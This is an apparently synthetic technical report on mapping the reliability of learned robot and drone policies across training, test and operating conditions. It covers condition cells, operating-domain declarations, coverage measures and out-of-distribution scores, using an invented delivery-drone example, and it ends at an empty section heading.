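# Mapping the reliability of a learned policy when training, test and operating conditions differ

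## Why a test score does not tell how an agent will do in operation

An AI agent, such as a delivery drone or a warehouse robot, acts on a policy, a learned rule for turning observations into actions. Developers often produce policies by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. They then test the finished policy and report a success rate, which measures how well it performs under the test conditions. In operation, the wind, light, load and surroundings will be different, and a policy that almost never failed in testing may fail often.

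Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated drone under different conditions in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a navigation study funded by the US Army. They reported that the drone succeeded in 100% of test flights under baseline conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, the success rate in wind rose to 95%.

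The team's later paper, *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), describes the tests more fully. The team trained the policy for 20 million time steps to deliver packages through a simulated forest. To test obstacle avoidance, they placed the drone at a fixed distance from a tree, with the target on the far side, and flew 20 times in each condition. The new obstacle was a cluster of three trees. With a single tree, the drone succeeded every time in still air and in a breeze of 2.25 m/s, in 95% of flights at 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. The paper calls 9 m/s "medium wind", so the 55% in the earlier slides probably belongs to that speed. The slides give the 95% after retraining without a wind speed or a number of flights, and the paper leaves the retraining results to future work. That figure therefore has the least support of the four, though one would expect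 retraining to help.

### Reliability, cells and distributions

Each of those flights was an episode, one attempt at the task from a starting situation to success or failure. Reliability is the probability that the policy completes a stated task acceptably under stated conditions, and the share of successful episodes estimates that probability.

Whether a policy performs acceptably depends on the criterion used. In *CORE-RL* (2026), one policy drove a simulated car for 10,000 episodes with the car's mass and friction both cut to three quarters of normal. It failed the task in 0.02% of episodes but exceeded a fixed safety budget in 19.3%. The criterion in the drone study is similarly ambiguous. Its slides describe the drone as keeping the required distance from the tree in the baseline flights, while the paper counts all 20 flights as successes even though the drone came closer than the required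 0.25 m in some of them.

A condition is a feature of the task or surroundings that can vary, such as wind, lighting or the position of an object. A cell is one combination of condition values, such as gusty wind in darkness. Each combination needs its own cell because difficulties can add up or interact. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) reports that in drone landing tests, failure rates rose by up to 60% under combined disturbances when training had not prepared the policy for them.

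The training, test and operating distributions describe how often each condition occurs in training, in testing and in real use. A single test score is an average over conditions, each weighted by how often it came up in the test. If the conditions where the policy does badly are more common in operation, the score overstates how well the policy will do there, even if it behaves the same way in each condition as it did in the test. Anyone using test results as a forecast therefore needs to reweight them to match the operating distribution. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction in its report AI 800-3 between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that the two can differ meaningfully.

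A policy's success rate can fall sharply when conditions change. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned policy for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. Earlier work had developed the policy on dry asphalt from one starting state and reported 90.11% success. Across 1,152 simulated trials with other weather, starting states and settings, the policy met the original tolerance on the turn in 18.7% of trials. Also requiring the car to be settled at the end lowered this to 16.9%, so the stricter criterion explains very little of the drop.

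Like the 90.11%, the 16.9% is an average over one test distribution, so it does not measure the policy's reliability on real roads. The researchers gave every combination on their grid equal weight, but on real roads some combinations are more common than others. They also varied two of the policy's own thresholds for switching from one phase of the turn to the next, so part of the drop comes from changing the policy rather than its surroundings. Acceptance ranged from 0% to 56.2% depending on those two thresholds alone.

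An average score can also hide a decline in some conditions. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tested each version of a robot policy saved during training on the same 500 conditions, with 32 attempts at each. Late in training, the share of conditions with many successes rose, but so did the share with none. A developer who watched only the mean success rate could miss that the policy was starting to fail every time in conditions where it had sometimes succeeded.

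### What can change between the test and operation

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of an agent's interaction with its surroundings into components that can change separately. Three of these components matter most when an agent moves from testing to operation.

- **How often situations occur.** In the taxonomy this is the distribution of starting states, p(s₀). A drone company that expands from a sheltered valley to the coast will start more of its flights in gusts.
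- **How the world responds.** The transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. With a worn rotor, the same command in the same wind moves the drone less.
- **What the sensors report.** The observation mechanism, p(o | s), gives the probability of observation o when the true state is s. Dirt on a lens changes the picture while the scene stays as it was.

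How a change is classified depends partly on how the engineer defines the map's cells. If wind speed is one of the conditions on the map, a windier site changes how often each cell occurs. If the map omits wind, the same site will look like a change in how the drone responds to its commands, and the success rate within each cell will change without the map showing why.

A good result under one kind of change is weak evidence about performance under another. In experiments with small grid worlds, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods varied with the component they changed. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the observation mechanism. Sensor differences are therefore easy to neglect, and they need to be measured separately.

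### Chance, missing data and the simulator

With only 20 flights, luck alone can shift the score noticeably. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the results. If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true success rate. For 20 successes in 20 flights, the standard exact calculation gives a range from about 83% to 100%. For 18 successes the range is about 68% to 99%, and for 11 it is about 32% to 77%. The fall from 100% to 55% in wind is thus too large to attribute to luck, but 20 flights are too few to show whether the three trees were really harder than one.

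More episodes narrow the interval. With 10,000 episodes, *CORE-RL* could put an upper limit of 20.25% on an estimated failure rate of 19.33%. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in the sampled episodes, not for differences between the test and operation, so even a very long test in calm air gives a precise failure rate only for calm air.

Chance variation between episodes is called aleatoric uncertainty. Two flights in the same cell can end differently because a gust hits one of them at a bad moment, and more data will measure that variation but not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and is usually defined as uncertainty that more data would reduce.

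A developer cannot count on a larger training set to remove doubt about a cell when the additional data come from other cells. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows why, using a case with two regions and a hidden bit. All the training data come from the first region, where every label is a fair coin flip. In the second region, the label equals the hidden bit. No amount of data from the first region reveals anything about the bit, but one observation from the second region reveals it. Real conditions are seldom so cleanly separated, and a drone presumably learns something about gusts from flying in calm air.

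Most of the test results above come from simulators, which adds another source of error. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the mismatch between the two environments from the resulting difference in a policy's performance. A tolerant policy may do equally well in both despite a considerable mismatch. Other policies do well only in simulation because they exploit errors in the simulator's physics. The criterion for success may also differ between the two environments. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture.

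### The two maps

One response is to record results cell by cell instead of as a single score. A heatmap shows them as a grid with one square per cell, where each square's colour stands for a number. Two such heatmaps are useful together. This report calls them the "probability map" and the "simulator map", though these are not standard terms.

The probability map shows how likely each cell is to be unfamiliar to the policy or to cause an error. Whether a cell is unfamiliar depends partly on coverage, the extent to which training represented the operating conditions. An input unlike those in training is called out of distribution. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where almost everything its sensors pick up is new.

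The simulator map shows the success rate measured in simulation in each cell, and its question is "does the policy succeed here?"

Policies tend to fail where they lack training, but not consistently enough for one map to show both unfamiliar conditions and likely failures. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that training had exposed their drone too little to disturbances such as wind. A probability map might therefore have marked all the windy cells as unfamiliar, yet the policy succeeded in 95% of flights at 4.5 m/s and only 55% at 9 m/s. In the J-turn trials, night made no difference, with 16.8% accepted by day and 17.0% at night, because the manoeuvre did not depend on a camera. A policy can also do badly in familiar cells if the task there is hard or the training was poor.

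A probability map based on the agent's observations can also miss some changes altogether. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera shows a mirror image. The camera reports "left" 70% of the time in both periods. Every report in the second period is wrong, but nothing looks unfamiliar before the agent starts to move.

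The simulator map, by contrast, records outcomes, which operators care about, but only those produced by the simulator's own physics and sensors. When Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared their simulated turns with two turns by a real car, they found simulated sideways forces of about 4.9 g, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. A high success rate in a cell is weaker evidence if the simulator is wrong there, and an operator cannot tell from the map whether it is. Nor can the operator tell from a success rate whether the policy had relevant training or succeeded because of a quirk of the simulation. A cell that scores well on the simulator map and badly on the probability map is a natural candidate for a real trial.

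### An invented drone example

The calculations in later sections use an invented delivery drone. Each episode is one delivery, made in calm or gusty air and in daylight or at night, which gives four cells. "Calm" means calm air in daylight, "gusty" means gusts in daylight, and "dark" means calm air at night.

| Cell | Share of training and test episodes | Share of episodes in operation |
|---|---|---|
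| Calm | 70% | 40% |
| Gusty | 20% | 30% |
| Dark | 10% | 20% |
| Gusty and dark | 0% | 10% |

The developer tested the drone in the same mix of conditions as in training, so one column covers both. The drone has never flown in gusts at night, either in training or in a test, but the operator expects one in ten deliveries to take place in those conditions.

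## Choosing the conditions that the map will show

The invented drone has a map of four cells because its developer chose two conditions, wind and light, and gave each two levels. A real drone also meets rain, cold, heavy parcels, ageing batteries and low sun. The developer has to decide which of these to include as axes. This choice limits both maps, because a map cannot separate good cases from bad ones by a condition it leaves out.

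### Declaring an operating domain

The choice starts from the operating domain, the declared set of conditions under which the agent may work. Guidance documents usually call this the operational design domain. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines it as the conditions for which developers specifically designed an AI component, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) quotes that definition and adds the difficulty that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

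In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under EASA's guidance, the test data should also cover the whole domain with enough "completeness and representativeness". According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative if they follow the distribution that the domain prescribes.

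The drone's tests include no flights in gusts at night and too many in calm daylight, and fixing one fault does not fix the other. A test set that copies the operating distribution puts few episodes in rare cells, while an even spread gives rare cells too much weight in the overall score. An even spread is often better for a map, because the developer can reweight the cells afterwards, but reweighting cannot replace missing episodes.

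The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) similarly requires testers to define the operational space, collect evidence on performance across all of it, and detail how the data cover the expected conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that testers first break down the mission and the system, then list every relevant input and output, then note which factors they can control, and only then build a table of tests.

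Neither the American manual nor the European rules yet specify what a developer must do for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The manual excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. EASA's 2025 proposed specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Developers can still apply the method to these policies.

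The form of the declaration is also only partly standardized. For road vehicles, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and a format for the definition. Aviation developers have less guidance, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a table format.

A table for the drone could start from the mission "deliver parcels of up to 2 kg from one depot, by day and night, in dry weather". For each part of the mission, the developer identifies what can vary and chooses a measurable quantity, a unit and a range. The developer can use "gusty" as a condition only after defining how strong the gusts are and where to measure them, because the wind at rooftop height can differ from the wind at a weather station. Stefani and colleagues similarly suggest translating time of day into ranges of illuminance.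 Each range should come from records of the place of operation, not from the settings available in the simulator.

| Condition | Measure | Declared range | Treatment on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Strongest gust at flight height, m/s | 0 to 12 | Calm up to 5, gusty above 5 |
| Light | Illuminance at ground level, lux | 0 to 120,000 | Dark below 10, daylight from 10 |
| Parcel | Mass, kg | 0 to 2 | No axis: every cell mixes all masses |
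| Rain | Rainfall, mm per hour | 0 | No axis: the drone stays on the ground |

A declaration that gives only a range for each parameter can permit combinations that the operator would not accept. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish parameters and their ranges from the relations between parameters, such as how a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed. The drone's operator might accept gusts of 12 m/s with an empty hold but only 8 m/s with a full one. The table above would permit a full load in the strongest gust, so the declaration also needs a line that relates the gust limit to the load.

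### Reducing 100 million cells to a readable map

Researchers have tested a pick-and-place robot over eight conditions. If each had ten levels, the full grid would have 100 million cells. At 20 episodes per cell, it would need two billion episodes, which would take one computer 63 years at a second per episode. The Department of Defense's guidebook for autonomous systems lists factors of weather, terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions.

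The developer can remove cells that cannot occur or do not matter. Stefani and colleagues did this for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided relative altitude into 100 bins, the vertical speed of each aircraft into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 6.1 million combinations even before counting the system's previous advice. Their database held 1.97 million rows, so it could have filled at most a third of them. They then used the physics of the encounter to remove combinations, such as those where the aircraft are seconds from their closest approach but too far apart in altitude to collide. This removed about 60% of the combinations and, by their account, none that matter for safety. A 60% cut to 100 million cells would still leave 40 million, so the developer also has to give up some detail.

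One way to choose the conditions is to screen them in a small experiment and keep only those that change the success rate. Changing one condition at a time from a baseline takes 73 settings for eight conditions at ten levels, but misses any condition that matters only in combination, such as a heavy parcel that lowers the success rate only in gusts. Testing every combination of the lowest and highest levels takes 256 settings and exposes such interactions. However, it misses failures in the middle of a range, such as those of a camera that works at noon and at midnight but may fail when the sun is low.

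A screening result applies only to the policy that was screened. A developer who dropped light from the map because darkness did not affect the J-turn would have to restore it if the policy later used a camera.

Coarser bins keep all eight conditions but show each in less detail. Using three levels per condition instead of ten reduces the grid to 6,561 cells. For the simulated drone's flights around a single tree, one bin from 0 to 9 m/s would show an average success rate of about 88% and hide the steep fall near 9 m/s. Bins should therefore be narrow where the success rate changes fast or where the operator may want to set a limit. Stefani and colleagues set bin sizes by how critical each parameter is.

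Dividing conditions into bins assumes that the policy behaves much the same throughout each bin. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI models can be sensitive to small changes in input, which makes it risky to generalise from particular tests. Stefani and colleagues' completeness rule requires at least one data point in every bin, but this does not remove the risk. They acknowledge that meeting the rule is a precondition for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

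A slice varies two conditions and holds the other six at fixed values. Eight conditions give 28 slices, each a heatmap of 100 squares. These are easy to read, and each square stands for one real cell. But if the fixed values are always the baseline, the 28 slices together contain only 2,341 different cells out of 100 million, and none in which more than two conditions differ from the baseline. Every slice could therefore be entirely green even if the policy fails whenever wind, darkness and a heavy parcel coincide.

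A projection also shows two conditions, but each square summarises all the combinations of the other six, which is a million cells in the full grid. An average projection hides rare failures. If nine cells succeed 99% of the time and a tenth succeeds 20% of the time, their plain average is 91%. The average also depends on how often the developer assumes each hidden combination occurs. A worst-case projection shows the lowest success rate among the hidden cells. It doesn't show how rare that cell is, and the measured rate may be low partly by chance. If all million cells have a true success rate of 95% and the developer runs 20 episodes in each, there is about a 94% chance that at least one cell will show 60% or less. Before marking a square as dangerous, the developer should run its worst cell again with fresh episodes.

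An average projection weighted by the operating distribution suits a forecast of overall success, while the worst case matters more for a safety limit. Where the two differ widely in a square of the map, the result there depends heavily on something that is not on either axis, and a slice through that square can help to find it.

### Conditions that people name and conditions learned from data

In all of these methods, people name the conditions. For a robot arm that picks objects off a table, they typically name the object's position, shape and weight, the lighting, the camera angle, the table surface and the clutter. An engineer can set such conditions in a simulator, and an operator can check them before starting work. But people tend to name what they would find difficult, and a neural network may respond to something else, such as a reflection or the texture of the background.

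Alternatively, an algorithm can find the conditions. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, did this for a network that estimates the distance to obstacles from a simulated car's camera. They generated 80,000 images in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. They then used a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a statistical method best known for sorting documents into topics, to describe each image as a mixture of learned conditions. The method also used the size of the network's errors and its "strategy", meaning a group of similar activation patterns inside the network. This steered it towards differences that affected the network's behaviour and not just the look of the image. A condition associated with darkness, for example, could signal that the network might misjudge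 the distance to an embankment.

Further models used the learned conditions to predict the network's strategy and performance. The researchers report that the system identified more than 95% of the conditions that controlled competency, and predicted the network's strategy correctly in 90% of trials. Its predictions of performance had a reported "fidelity" of 80% when the researchers summarised the results over a few combinations of conditions, and 99% when they used the learned conditions in full. They do not explain how they converted the Brier score, the underlying measure, into a percentage, so these two figures are hard to compare with other work. Taken at face value, they show that the summary was easier to read but predicted performance less well.

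The study is weaker evidence that an algorithm can find conditions nobody thought of. The researchers had added rain, snow and darkness to the simulator themselves, and they learned the conditions from the network's training images. Recovering known differences from images is a useful check on the method, but finding an unforeseen difference in real operation is harder.

The two approaches can also work side by side, as in *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020). One method compares the robot's current camera image with places where a person has already judged its competence. The other starts from a written statement such as "is not competent in nature environments" and uses visual and verbal similarity to infer that a park probably counts as nature. The paper demonstrates the first method on recorded images from a robot that looked for people in an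 office building. After a person had told the robot that it did well in corridors and badly in a lab room, it recognised both kinds of place on a second run. This method needed no list of conditions, but a person had to judge each new kind of place. The written statement applies before the robot has gone anywhere, provided the statement is correct.

Christensen and colleagues keep the named axes but learn from data which region belongs to the operating domain. Each recorded operating point xᵢ gives nearby points x an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, and the combined affinity is α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). Two records that each give a point an affinity of 0.5 together give it 0.75. A point counts as inside the domain if its combined affinity reaches a set threshold. The learned region can capture relations that a table of ranges misses, such as the one between parcel mass and wind. But it shows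 where someone collected data, not necessarily where the policy works well, and it cannot include a parameter that nobody recorded.

### A trust map of flight paths

Baugh, Camlic and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Trust in AI*, went further and used a network to produce the map's axes. They labelled 480 real airliner flight paths between Atlanta and Orlando as normal, and 481 synthetic paths, made by varying a set of hand-made ones, as abnormal. They then turned each path into an image. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can approximately rebuild the image from them, gave each path a position on the map, with similar paths near one another. A second network learned to classify the paths as normal or abnormal, and the map's colours showed how far to trust each classification.

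The trust score has two ingredients:

- **Stability** measures whether the classifier relies on similar evidence for similar paths. The team used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. They aligned each image with its nearest neighbour on the map and calculated the rank correlation ρ between the two sets of highlights.
- **Uncertainty** is an estimate of the variance V of the classifier's output. The team derived it from how strongly the output responds to small changes in the network's parameters.

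They converted the correlation to z = arctanh(ρ) and divided z by its uncertainty to get t = z / √(V/ν), where ν is an effective number of degrees of freedom. Assuming t follows Student's t-distribution, they calculated a two-sided p-value and defined trust as 1 − p.

The map showed low trust in two regions. One contained paths that veered west over Alabama and Mississippi, where the classifier was uncertain, and the team suggested adding training examples there. The other lay along the border between normal and abnormal paths, where the highlights were unstable. The team also tested a classifier trained on handwritten digits by showing it letters. The letters mostly scored low and the digits high, with some overlap for lookalikes such as "B" and "8", so the score can help separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

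The formula does not support the team's further claim that a score of 0.95 means one can be 95% confident that a prediction is trustworthy. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if a starting assumption is true (here, roughly, that the two sets of highlights are unrelated), not the probability that the assumption is true. Calculating the second probability from the first requires knowing how common untrustworthy predictions are.

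Suppose, in the score's favour, that only 5% of untrustworthy predictions reach 0.95, while half of trustworthy ones do. If 100 of 1,000 predictions are untrustworthy, 5 of them reach 0.95 along with 450 trustworthy ones, so about 1% of the high scores go to untrustworthy predictions. If 900 are untrustworthy, 45 of them reach 0.95 along with 50 trustworthy ones, and the share rises to 47%.

The formula also gives a correlation of −0.9 the same trust as one of +0.9, because the test is two-sided. Yet a correlation of −0.9 means that the classifier relied on nearly opposite evidence for two similar paths. The team assumes, too, that z has a standard deviation of 1 when the highlights are unrelated, whatever the image size. For a correlation calculated from n independent pairs, the standard deviation of z is usually about 1/√(n − 3), but that value does not apply directly here either, because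 neighbouring pixels are not independent.

A direct test would check the score's calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. One would collect new paths with scores near 0.95 and count how many the classifier got right. With 100 such paths and a true rate of 95%, the count would usually fall between 91 and 99, so 100 paths are enough to expose a large error. The team reports no such check. They marked misclassified paths in red, but they drew the map from the same paths they had used to train the classifier. Until someone checks calibration on new paths, the score is better read as a ranking than as a probability.

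The experiment has two limitations for a drone developer. All the normal paths were real and all the abnormal ones synthetic, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell recorded paths from hand-made ones. More importantly, the map describes a classifier, not a policy that acts. A classifier's wrong answer about one image does not affect the next image, but a drone that misjudges a gust drifts to a new position, gets a different view and may make a larger mistake. Whether it delivers the parcel depends on the whole sequence of decisions, which scores for individual decisions do not capture.

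The learned axes also have no units, so an operator cannot turn a position on the map into a rule such as "do not fly above 8 m/s", and retraining the autoencoder can rearrange the whole map. The axes reflect what makes images look different, which may not be what makes the task hard. They are most useful for finding candidate conditions. If failures cluster in one region, an engineer can look at the examples there, work out what they share and add it to the map as a named condition.

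### The condition nobody listed

However the developer chooses the conditions, some will be missing. A missing condition makes success rates vary within a cell by more than chance can explain, but the developer can see this only by grouping the episodes so that the condition differs between groups. Without such grouping, if half the flights in a cell have a 95% chance of success and half have 65%, the record looks just like that of a cell where every flight has an 80% chance.

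Suppose the drone flies 20 times a day in gusty daylight and succeeds in 80% of flights overall. If no other condition affected success, the daily number of successes would average 16, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Now suppose the depot sends out heavy parcels on alternate days, and success is 65% on those days and 95% on the others. The average is still 16, but the daily counts cluster around 13 and 19, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. Statisticians call this excess spread overdispersion. If each day had the same mixture of heavy and light parcels, the daily counts would not have this excess spread, and the developer would have to group the flights by something else, such as customer or aircraft.

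The search therefore depends on what the developer has logged. The developer can easily record site, date, aircraft, battery age, temperature and software version, even when the map has no axis for any of them. In a simulator, the developer can also repeat an exact starting situation many times with new random disturbances. If the policy nearly always succeeds from some situations in a cell and nearly always fails from others, the outcome depends on some property of the situation that the map does not show. For example, a map of the J-turn trials by weather and starting state alone would have hidden the large effect of the two switching thresholds.

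Even good logs cannot show the effect of a condition that stayed constant throughout testing. If every simulated flight used a new battery, the results in each cell will not vary with battery age, and the effect of ageing will appear only in operation, as a success rate below the one on the map. Keeping a condition constant in training can also leave the policy with a blind spot, a situation in which it errs because its training did not include a difference that matters.

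Once the developer has found the missing condition, adding it to the map leaves less data in each cell. Splitting parcel mass into light and heavy turns the drone's four cells into eight, each with about half as many flights. Even ten successes in ten flights narrow the success rate only to between about 69% and 100%, a wider range than 20 successes in 20 flights would give.

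## Mapping how well training covers the operating conditions

Once the developer has fixed the conditions and cells, building the first part of the probability map mostly involves counting episodes. The developer needs a log of training episodes and a log of episodes at the place of operation. The operating log can come from sources other than the agent. For example, if a drone has not yet flown its routes, the developer can use wind records and the times of past van deliveries to estimate how often a flight would have met gusts or darkness.

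### From two logs to a map

The developer assigns every episode in both logs to a cell, using the same definitions. If "gusty" means gusts above 5 m/s at flight height in the training simulator, it must mean the same in the operating log. Both logs must also be counted in the same unit, such as episodes or flying time. In reinforcement learning a crash usually ends the episode, so a cell where the half-trained policy kept crashing can hold many episodes but little flying time.

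Suppose that cell c has n(c) of the N training episodes and m(c) of the M operating episodes. The map then uses four quantities:

- The training share is T(c) = n(c) / N.
- The operating share is O(c) = m(c) / M.
- The ratio of operating to training share is r(c) = O(c) / T(c). Above 1, the cell is more common in operation than in training.
- The covered fraction is C(k) = Σ O(c), summed over the cells with n(c) ≥ k. It is the share of operation that falls in cells with at least k training episodes.

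For the invented drone, suppose the training log holds 1,000 episodes and the operating log 100.

| Cell | Training episodes | Training share | Operating share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 700 | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Gusty | 200 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Dark | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Gusty and dark | 0 | 0% | 10% | Undefined |

For any k from 1 to 100, the covered fraction is 90%, and the other 10% of deliveries fall in a cell with no training data. If k is 150, the dark cell no longer counts as covered, and the covered fraction drops to 70%. A covered fraction therefore means little unless the developer states k.

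The ratio does not show whether a cell has enough data. In a log of a million episodes, dark flights would still have a ratio of 2, but the policy would have trained on 100,000 of them. A learning curve is a better guide to k because it shows how success rises with the amount of training data. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) measured such curves for policies that learned from human demonstrations to pick up a ball with a small robot arm. A policy called ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. Another policy, π0.5, started from a pretrained model and succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations, so k depends on the policy as well as the task.

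The operating shares are estimates. If 10 of 100 logged deliveries were in gusts at night, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 5% to 18%. A cell with a true share of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of that size.

Some operating episodes, such as a delivery in sleet, may fit no cell. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from automated driving that separate this problem from missing training data. One estimates how much of the operating domain the recorded scenarios cover, and the other estimates how much of the driving data the scenario catalogue covers. The drone's developer should likewise report the share of deliveries that fit no cell, because dropping them would make coverage look better than it is.

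### Measuring the mismatch with one number

Maps with thousands of cells are hard to compare, so developers may also want a single measure of how far the training and operating distributions differ. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ O(c) ln(O(c) / T(c)), which is zero when the operating share O(c) equals the training share T(c) in every cell. An empty training cell would make D infinite, so the researchers give each empty cell a floor probability of one in a million.

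For the drone, D is then 1.19, of which 1.15 comes from the one empty cell. A floor of one in a hundred would lower D to 0.28 and move the same data from "fail" to "moderate" on the paper's suggested scale. For this reason, the researchers fix and document one floor for all parameters, but a reader still needs to know how much of D comes from empty cells.

The researchers' own data show why filled bins are not enough. In simulated encounters between aircraft, relative altitude values filled 90% of the bins, yet D was 1.04. Most of the values lay within 500 feet of zero, while the distribution assumed for operation extended to about 2,800 feet on either side. The same data scored 0.17 on a second measure, Cramér's V, which is rated "good". By the paper's formula, a V of 0.17 means moving about 8% of the data to other bins would be enough to match the target. That is hard to reconcile with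 such a narrow cluster, so the "good" rating is doubtful.

The method compares one parameter at a time and leaves combinations to a separate step. For the drone, the first step would show gusts in 20% of training episodes and darkness in 10%, but not that the two never occurred together.

### When the inputs do not fit into bins

A camera image has far too many pixels to sort images into bins by pixel value. The developer can instead score how unfamiliar each operating input is and colour each cell of the map by the share of its inputs that score above a threshold.

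The simplest score is the distance to the nearest training example, d(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖. It needs no extra training, and an engineer can look up the nearest example and compare it with x. Cowling located the ball in every recorded episode and found that the median distance from a new ball position to the nearest training position fell from 19 mm with 12 demonstrations to 5 mm with 200.

The result depends on which variables the distance measure includes. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) measures the position of a robot's gripper relative to the target object, so an approach seen in training still counts as near the training data when the object moves. But the measure leaves out orientation, so a gripper in the right place but turned the wrong way counts as near too. A single stray training example can also make the conditions around it look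 covered.

Kernel density estimation reduces that last problem by adding up contributions from all the training examples, with nearer ones counting more, so a hundred nearby examples count for more than one. In d dimensions, the estimate from N training examples xᵢ is p̂(x) = (1 / Nhᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h), where K is usually a bell-shaped curve and h sets its width. If h is too small, the map shows gaps between neighbouring examples, and if it is too large, real gaps disappear.

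Christensen and colleagues also have to choose a threshold for their kernel-based operating domain. They set it using records held back from the construction and a stated limit on how many valid points the domain may exclude. They prefer kernels to a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data. If a drone trained with full loads in calm air and with no load in strong gusts, the hull would include half loads in moderate gusts, conditions the drone may never have flown in.

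Both methods weaken as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, a box that holds 1% of evenly spread data has sides one tenth as long as the full range. In ten dimensions, each side spans 63% of the range, so the closest 1% of examples are no longer near. Distances between raw images are also misleading because a slight tilt of the camera changes most of the pixels without changing the task.

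### Distance inside the policy's network

A policy's network turns each image into features, a shorter list of numbers from which it calculates an action. The distance between two images' features can be small even when the images differ in ways the policy has learned to ignore. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) argues that anomalies in a policy's features indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observations.

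Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tested how well such distances predict success, condition by condition. They used the cosine distance to the nearest training observation,

s(o) = minᵢ [1 − φ(o)·φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(oᵢ)‖)],

where φ(o) is the list of features for observation o, and averaged it over the five or ten nearest neighbours. They had no photographs of the new conditions, so they used an image-editing model to add them to ordinary photographs. They then set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it matched the policy's known failure rate of about 35%. For each new condition, they predicted a success rate of one minus the share of edited images above the threshold.

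In more than 500 trials of two policies on a real robot arm under twelve conditions, the predictions were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.09. The predictions for the first policy were therefore about as accurate as the trials could show, but those for the second contained real error. No theory guarantees that the share of unfamiliar images equals the share of failures, so a developer would have to repeat this check for each new policy. The method also misses any change that doesn't appear in the camera images, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

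Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show a more basic weakness. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so the features it computed for the two overlapped. A standard feature distance separated dogs from the familiar images with a score of only 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such an overlap may be harmless in a policy, as when a drone's network ignores the colour of a roof, but it is dangerous if the network also ignores a thin cable.

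If the developer has records of failures, a probe (a model trained on the features to predict failure) can do better than simple feature distances. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that these distances do well on a few benchmarks and that learned probes improve on them. But a probe predicts failure directly and doesn't measure coverage.

### Density models and "Validate on Sim, Detect on Real"

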